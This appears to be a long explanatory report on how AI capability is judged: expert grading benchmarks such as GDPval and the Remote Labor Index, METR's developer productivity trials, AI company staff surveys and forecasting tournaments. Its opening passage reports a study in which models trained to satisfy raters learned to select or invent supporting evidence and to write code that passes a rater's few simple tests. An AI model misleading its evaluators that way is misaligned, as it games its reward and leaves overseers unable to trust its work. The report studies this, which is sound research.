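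The training made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. Raters accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. On the reading questions, the models learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the few simple tests a rater would try.

The people who checked the programs could program, but this did not protect them from being misled when time was short. The experiment shows that training a model to satisfy raters can raise their error rate. It does not show how often current models mislead people, because it used models that are now far behind the leading ones, and companies have since added other kinds of training, such as rewarding programs that pass thorough automatic tests.

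### Professionals comparing finished work

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI tried to avoid the weaknesses of crowd grading by recruiting people from the occupation concerned. It started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US economic output, then chose the occupations in each sector that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work. This gave 44 occupations, from nurses to lawyers. People with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, any files needed and a human expert's finished work.

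Another expert from the same occupation then compared the human's work with a model's, both unlabeled, and chose the better one or called a tie. The main results cover 220 of the tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. A single comparison took more than an hour on average.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original test, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Companies have released stronger models since then.

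Work that loses in GDPval can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing entries, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". The experts judged the work bad or worse in about 29% of ratings and catastrophic in roughly 3%, for instance because it contained a wrong diagnosis. An employer might accept many of the losing entries and still refuse to use the model because of that 3%.

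The tasks also leave out part of the job. A GDPval request specifies what to do and where to find the information, whereas an employee often has to work that out. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. They also excluded work that needs much tacit skill or communication with other people. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems to become more useful in practice as scores on such tests rise, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

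### Workers grading 41 models

GDPval covers a few dozen well-paid occupations in depth, while *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers far more of the labour market with shorter tests. The researchers started from the O\*NET task list and used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They then used GPT-5 to turn each task into a short workplace scenario with all the necessary information, and collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

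The graders were US participants on the survey site Prolific who had at least six months' experience in the occupation. They first confirmed that a scenario was realistic, then rated five answers without being told that AI had written them. On a scale from 1 to 9, a rating of 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 meant it matched the work of an average employee, and 9 meant it was better than that.

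Across 60,845 ratings, 60% of the answers were usable without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average employee's work and 27% were better. These figures are averages over a period of fast progress. For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

These graders fall between crowd raters and the GDPval experts. Six months in a job is enough to recognise a normal answer but perhaps not a subtle error. They also had no human answer to compare with, so each grader relied on their own idea of an "average employee". The 12,078 scenarios had five answers each, making 60,390 answers, and almost every answer got only one rating, so the ratings cannot show how often two workers would have agreed.

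The differences between occupations may partly reflect the graders' standards. Answers for legal work had the lowest success rate, at 49.8%, and those for installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69.0%. The written part of a repairer's job may be easier for AI, but lawyers may also grade more strictly because finding faults in documents is part of their job. The test included no human answers, so we can't tell how strictly they would have graded a colleague.

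The format also limits the result. Graders saw answers of at most 700 words, even for tasks they said would take a person days. An answer that short can describe a plan for a project, but it cannot contain the drawings, the working software or the months of follow-up. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge leaving out tasks that require a worker to open files or deal repeatedly with other people.

### Whole freelance projects

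*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to complete paid jobs. It uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The projects range from architectural plans and animated advertisements to data analysis, and cost an average of $632.60. Each includes the client's instructions, the input files and the work a professional delivered.

Graders compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. Three people grade each project and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

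When the index came out in October 2025, the best system, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The latest leading score is 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which is consistent with 38 successes in all 240 projects. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported 16.1% in July, but that figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

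| | GDPval | Mertens and colleagues | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders | Experienced professionals | Workers with at least six months in the job | Trained graders and subject experts |
| Median human time per task | 5 hours | 2.75 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Question | Which version is better? | Would a manager use it without edits? | Would a client accept it in place of the professional's? |
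| Result | 83.0% (GPT-5.4) | 60% (41 models) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

Differences between models explain only a little of the gap between these results. GPT-5 was tested on both of the harder benchmarks in 2025, with a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval but an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Longer projects are not the main reason either. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which announced the newer scores, the systems did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

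The kind of work better explains the difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval has many reports and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index has many 3D models, videos and sound files, which AI systems have trouble checking for mistakes. In 2025, graders for the Remote Labor Index found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI systems' deliveries and missing parts in 35.7%. One system delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. A crowd rater could have spotted that, so these early failures are little evidence of whether expert graders were necessary.

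Professional graders became more necessary as the AI systems' work improved. One client wanted a floor plan, a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A grader could see this only by opening the 3D file.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human graders with an AI grader. It adjusted the AI grader until its pass rate on older systems matched the human figure of about 3%. On newer systems, the AI grader was far too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human graders passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's when they passed 8.33%. It still ranked the systems in nearly the right order. As with crowd raters, a grader that works well on crude output may fail once the output looks professional.

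People who need the work can also be strict graders. Staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on their own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they use for colleagues. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, and none met the standard for an employee. These graders know what the work is for, but they come from a single organisation and have an interest in whether AI can replace them.

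### How far professionals can be trusted

Professionals often disagree about which of two pieces of work is better. Pairs of GDPval graders agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one called a tie. Picking the winner by coin toss would give 50%. If every comparison had a right answer and graders made independent errors, 71% agreement would mean each grader was right about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71).

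Errors of this size pull win rates towards 50%. If a model's work is truly better than the human's on 30% of tasks, graders who are right 82% of the time would prefer it on about 37% (0.82 × 30% + 0.18 × 70%). The same errors make a very strong model look weaker than it is. Agreement was also lower for the more capable models, whose work was harder to tell apart from the human's.

The Remote Labor Index reports that graders agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed, but nearly every project failed when the researchers calculated that figure. Two graders who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. The figure shows that the graders were similarly strict, but it is little evidence of whether they would pick the same successes. When graders compared two AI versions, with the option to call them equal, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% for random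 answers. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on passes and failures to fall as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

Narrow yes-or-no criteria, like those in *APEX-Accounting*, reduce disagreement, but they can miss what a client cares about, as the failed checklists for design projects showed.

Removing the labels also does not guarantee blind grading. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that experts may have recognised some models by their style. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. In a 2025 study by Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer, five people who often used AI for writing judged whether each of 300 articles was written by a person or an AI. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article. The professionals with the most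 experience of AI may therefore be the hardest to keep blind, and their opinions of AI may then affect the grades they give.

Presentation influences professionals as well as crowds. Claude Opus 4.1 won the original GDPval comparison mainly through its layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating accurately. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check the appearance of its files and gave it a few other aids, its win rate rose by about five points. Graders were right to count formatting, since it is part of professional work, but a client who needs correct figures may care about it much less than they did.

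Careful checking also takes a long time. GPT-5 produced its GDPval work about 90 times faster than the experts, who needed 404 minutes on average. Reviewing a piece of work took an expert 109 minutes, and an expert who rejected it then had to do the task themselves. With those steps included, using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as working without it. Graders for the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11.4 minutes on projects that had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours. In that time, a grader can notice a missing video but might miss a wrong measurement in a building plan.

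The newest systems make such faults harder to find because they correct the obvious ones before delivery. For its latest tests, the Center for AI Safety had a separate AI critic inspect each project and send it back for revision until the critic approved it or the money ran out. This improved the work, but the faults that reached the human graders were increasingly ones the critic had missed.

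## Judging AI by working with it

Someone who works with an AI system every day sees much more of it than a grader does, including the failed attempts and the time it takes to fix them. But daily users do each task only once, either with AI or without it, so to judge how much AI helps them, they have to imagine how long the task would have taken the other way.

### A trial with experienced programmers

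In early 2025, METR compared programmers' impressions of AI with their working times. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a reported bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the average task took two hours.

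Because the developers wrote their lists before the draw, AI could not affect which tasks counted. Several earlier workplace studies had measured lines of code or the number of finished changes. Both measures can rise without anyone getting more done, for example because AI writes wordier code.

Becker and colleagues also described the experiment to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts from AI companies and universities and offered them money for accurate forecasts. They did not include crowd raters or superforecasters.

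| | Change in working time with AI | Error in AI's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 58 points |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 57 points |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 43 points |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 39 points |
| Measured result | 19% more | – |

The confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time with AI. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers, but it is clearer that they misjudged AI's effect. Even if AI had added only 2% to the time, their final estimate would have been 22 percentage points too favourable.

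The developers were closer than either group of outside experts, and the machine learning experts did no better than the economists. Knowing how AI systems work apparently didn't help much in predicting how they would perform in a large, old project with strict standards.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones but were wrong about how much time AI would save. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. On a simple average, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. Adjusting for the difficulty the developers had forecast reduced the figure to 19%.

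Working with AI during the trial barely changed the developers' minds, but the beginners in the laboratory trial became less convinced that AI was helping them. The beginners may have learned more from experience because their failures were obvious, whereas a developer who takes an extra hour on a task still finishes it and can't see how long it would have taken without AI.

### Why AI slowed the developers down

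Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, using interviews, surveys and screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other nine.

One of the five was the developers' optimism itself. Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who realised that it was costing time could have stopped. The other four concerned the work and the tools:

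- The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The slowdown was larger on tasks that they rated as familiar.
- The projects were large and complex. Developers reported that AI sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one lost at least an hour trying to use it before starting again without it.
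- AI lacked the developers' tacit knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay so that older versions would keep working.

The screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. Checking and cleaning up the answers took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They also spent somewhat more time idle.

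Some developers said that working with AI took less effort. That could explain why it felt faster, but Becker and colleagues could not establish whether people were accepting slower work because it was easier. They also could not rule out that developers did more than the task required when they had AI. Developers using AI wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the task, although the difference could be due to chance.

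Lack of practice with Cursor does not explain the slowdown well. Developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount, and others showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Old models do not explain the slowdown either, since most developers used some of the best available at the time. But the comparisons between subgroups are only suggestive, because 16 developers are too few to divide up reliably.

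The slowdown also applies to a particular kind of work. Developers found AI useful for tasks they had not done before, and one thought it had saved three hours on an unfamiliar tool. Someone starting a small project from scratch might have saved time even in early 2025.

### A follow-up without a fair comparison

The trial provides little evidence about current tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to update it, but announced in February 2026 that the experiment no longer gave a reliable comparison (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones had worked on more than 800 tasks, but many of the people METR approached did not want to do half their work without AI.

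Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the first nine, the experiment shows no saving.

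The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include a slowdown, but METR thinks AI was probably saving developers more time than this by early 2026.

Other problems made the figures harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent was running, had trouble saying how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

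The refusals show that many developers had come to value AI highly. They are weaker evidence that AI saved time, because developers in the first trial had also wanted to keep using Cursor. But that trial tested tools from early 2025, and its result should not be taken as a measure of today's much more capable ones.

### Speed and value

"How much does AI help you?" can have several correct answers, because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) illustrates this with a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, writing a document and making a code change each take an hour, and the engineer does four of each per day. AI then halves the time for a code change. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work but now completes eight code changes.

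| Work to compare | Time without AI | Time with AI | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old workload: 4 documents, 4 changes | 8 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
| New workload: 4 documents, 8 changes | 12 hours | 8 hours | 50% |

Both figures are correct, but neither shows how much more valuable the engineer's work has become. The old workload leaves out the benefit of doing more of what AI has made easier, and the new one includes four extra changes the engineer had not considered worth making before.

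The gain in value normally lies between the two, and the exact figure depends on how useful the extra changes are. METR supposes that documents and changes are worth most in combination:

Value = √(documents × changes)

The engineer's output then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41%. The three figures differ more when AI saves more time. If a code change took five hours before AI and takes one hour with it, the gain is 67% on the old workload, 200% on the new one and 124% in value.

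This ordering assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly. The developers in METR's first trial did not know this, so they could have spent their time on tasks where AI slowed them down.

AI can make people much faster without making their work much more valuable. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the academic can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would never have spent 120 hours on the website, and it may add little to the research. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick.

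Epoch AI treats its own estimates of time saved as an upper limit for the same reason. It used language models to estimate how long engineers would have needed to reproduce AI-assisted work by hand, but without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

### What technical workers say they gain

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI affected the speed and value of their work. They included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI.

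Respondents answered three questions: how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI; how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who says that a month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that they would have produced half as much value in one month. The answers were less consistent than that, which suggests that people were not reporting a figure they already knew.

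METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial and may have lowered their answers to allow for overconfidence. METR leans slightly towards this explanation, but its staff may also have corrected too far, or their work may benefit less from AI.

The highest answers look doubtful. Seven people put their gain at ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could find public examples of work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gain. It removed ten other respondents from the original 359 because their answers were too inconsistent.

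The survey cannot show what a typical technical worker thinks. METR found people through GitHub, university directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to answer.

Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was under way. The developers in that trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%, which amounts to working about 1.3 times as fast. They actually worked about 0.84 times as fast with it. The two groups did different work, so this doesn't prove that the respondents were wrong about 2025. But the match between their memories and the developers' expectations isn't evidence that either was accurate.

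### Staff of AI companies as judges

Unlike other users, the people who build AI models can try a model before its release and know which parts of their own research it still cannot do. AI companies have used these builders' judgements in decisions about safety and to describe how much their staff are gaining from using AI.

Anthropic's safety policy imposed further safety requirements once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the company had seven technical staff test the model on their own research tasks for more than two hours. When asked afterward, none of them said it could completely automate the work of a junior machine learning researcher. But one estimated that the model had doubled their productivity, and said their job now consisted mainly of managing several AI agents.

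A model can therefore change research a great deal even when everyone correctly answers no. If it did 90% of a junior researcher's work, progress might already be much faster, but the company would still need someone to do the rest.

The staff's answers became more important as the automatic tests became too easy for the models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in February 2026, Anthropic said the model had reached the top of most of its tests of AI research ability. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold based mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them believed that three months of improvements to tools and supporting software would make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

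These samples are small. Even if Anthropic had picked the seven researchers at random, the fact that none said yes would be compatible with as many as 35% of all its researchers saying yes. For the sample of 16, in which nobody said yes either, the figure is 17%. A larger survey would give a better picture of what staff believe but would not show whether they are right.

METR (2026) made similar objections when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which also relied on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also argued that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

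### How a fourfold gain fits with official estimates

In March 2026, Anthropic polled about 130 staff on Slack about its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent reported four times their normal output. Yet the model's system card, published in April, described AI's effect on the company's overall pace of progress as "well short of" a doubling. A few weeks before the poll, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated the overall speed-up at 15% to 20%.

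These figures measure different things. AI research needs computing power as well as researchers, so making the researchers faster does not speed up progress by the same factor. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, cites a formula proposed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

Speed-up of research = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

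If computing power stays the same, researchers must become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research. A fourfold gain in productivity would multiply the pace by 4^0.55, or about 2.1. By this formula, the staff's answers still conflict with the system card, so the formula or at least one of the two estimates must be wrong. The staff may also have been estimating how much faster they do their new workload, which would exaggerate the gain in value.

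As another check, Kwa used the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers spent half their time on code before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, their total gain estimated with a standard economic model is the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times.

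At the time of the staff poll, the increase in code was smaller, at about 5.8 times, which gives a gain of 2.4. To reach a gain of four, staff would also have had to produce about 2.8 times as much of everything else, such as ideas for experiments and interpretations of results. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in the system card that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgement. But the calculation depends heavily on how researchers used to spend their time. If they spent three quarters of it on code, the same increase in code gives a gain of 3.7.

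Lines of code are also an uncertain measure of useful output. Kwa adjusts for wordier code and for programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and estimates a gain of around 2.5 for the second quarter. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Still, a record of output can show that a staff estimate is implausibly high, which another survey of the same people could not do.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends a survey, ideally run by an outside organisation, of staff who understand the different meanings of productivity and are interested in forecasting AI. Their answers would probably be more consistent, but they would still have to imagine how they would work without AI, which gets harder the longer they have used it.

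Habit also affects which work people do. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their work with Claude. Some of that work was probably valuable, but staff who count all the time it would have taken them without Claude as time saved will overstate what the company gained.

### Interest and outside checks

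An AI company has reasons both to overestimate and to underestimate how much its models raise productivity. A high estimate impresses customers and investors, while a lower one can keep the company below a safety threshold. The incentive to estimate low is strongest when the true figure is close to the threshold.

In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close that estimate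 was to the threshold of two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which avoids relying on what staff remember. But AI raters can also be wrong, as the Center for AI Safety found when its AI grader passed far too many freelance projects.

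The 26% also measures who led the work and doesn't directly measure how much faster or more valuable the research became. If Claude led many Cadillac tasks, its share could rise a lot while research progress hardly changed. The increase since February is more informative than the level, if the raters applied the same standard throughout.

METR staff then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, until late October, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main calculation gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models reduced the factor to 1.4.

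This estimate rests on benchmark scores rather than on how productive staff feel, but attributing the improvement to AI still took judgement. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other researchers cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

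## Forecasting test scores and dating abilities that have already arrived

Forecasts of test scores can be checked, unlike estimates of how much a researcher would have achieved without AI. If a forecaster says the best model will solve 40% of a set of problems by December, the score in December shows how close the forecast was. Such a forecast also depends on knowing what AI can do today, because a forecaster who is out of date will start from the wrong baseline.

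### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, and 38 of these had known answers by the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

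Four of the 38 questions were about AI's performance on difficult tests. Three covered MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows how likely each group had considered the actual results.

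| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scoring these probabilities as yes-or-no forecasts gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

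The four results were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. Someone who misjudged the general pace of progress in 2022 would have been wrong on every question, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent and the forecasters well calibrated, all four would have happened together about once in 32,000 tries given the superforecasters' probabilities, and once in 500 given the experts'.

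Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other groups in the tournament. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The experts may have forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters because they knew more, or just because they expected more of technology in general. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast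 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. AI scores were changing quickly, so assuming no change would have predicted them poorly.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had found the same error before the tournament, when he paid forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he recalls that the first results were among the high scores the forecasters had considered very unlikely, and that he and the other experts he talked to had also expected lower scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such work, recommends frequent forecasting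 contests on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for each type of forecaster.

### A monthly panel

The institute had begun something similar in June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. These members of the public were unusually diligent for crowd raters, as most had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies.

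Each question comes with the latest score and a rule for deciding the answer. For uncertain quantities, panellists give a median, a value they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and a value they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. They receive a fixed payment and can win prizes for accuracy. The median time spent on a survey was 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for members of the public.

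The expert group is selective. The institute first listed 1,773 experts, then expanded the list to about 4,000, of whom only about 7% took part. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered, which could matter because they see models before release. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this and other differences, but the weighting barely changed the results.

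One question in the first survey was about FrontierMath, a set of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. The best model had solved 19% of them in April 2025. The median expert predicted 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The superforecasters' predictions were similar, while the public's were 27%, 38% and 50%.

The best score at the end of 2025 was about 41%. By September 2026, it was 94%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and LEAP panellist. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2025 was ten percentage points too low, but still reasonable, because the result was just within the range that the typical expert considered most likely, which ran up to 41.3%. Their longer forecasts were far too low. The typical expert's *high*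 value for the end of 2030 was 93%, and AI passed it more than four years early.

Some of the jump may have come from corrections to the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI, which runs the test, fixed errors in 42% of the problems in a June 2026 update. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. But such errors cannot explain why the public expected so little progress between 2025 and 2030.

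Results on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, surprised experts even sooner. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of its hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

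These percentages are based on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post. When the panellists answered, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be as low as 15% or as high as 58%. The forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the highest recorded score. A forecast of that score needs to account for luck, which raises the highest of many scores, as on Chatbot Arena.

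AI progress also overtook the public's forecast from spring 2026 within weeks. LEAP asked about METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The longest time horizon for software tasks at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May. That was already above the public's forecast for December. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in late October still thought this was on track.

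### Straight lines and expected slowdowns

Percentage scores can make fast progress look slow at first. A typical test has some easy questions, some very hard ones and many in between, so a steadily improving model gains points slowly at first, faster in the middle, and slowly again once only the hardest questions are left.

Log-odds are a better scale for this kind of progress. If *p* is the share of questions a model gets right, the odds are *p* divided by the share it gets wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

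Log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Each increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A model that scores 10% has odds of 0.11. An increase of 1 in the log-odds raises its odds to 0.30, a score of 23%. The table continues in steps of 1 and compares the resulting scores with a straight line through the first two.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
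| Equal steps in log-odds | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 86% |
| Straight line | 10% | 23% | 36% | 50% | 63% |

A forecaster who drew the straight line would be nine points too low at the second step and 23 too low at the fourth. Todd gives this as one reason for his own errors, saying he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%.

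Straight-line thinking explains only part of the FrontierMath error, however. The best score had been about 1% in June 2024 and 19% in April 2025. Extending those two scores gives the following results:

| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Public's median forecast | 27% | 38% |
| Experts' median forecast | 31% | 55% |
| Straight line | about 34% | about 76% |
| Equal steps in log-odds | about 75% | over 99% |
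| Measured result | 41% | 94% by September 2026 |

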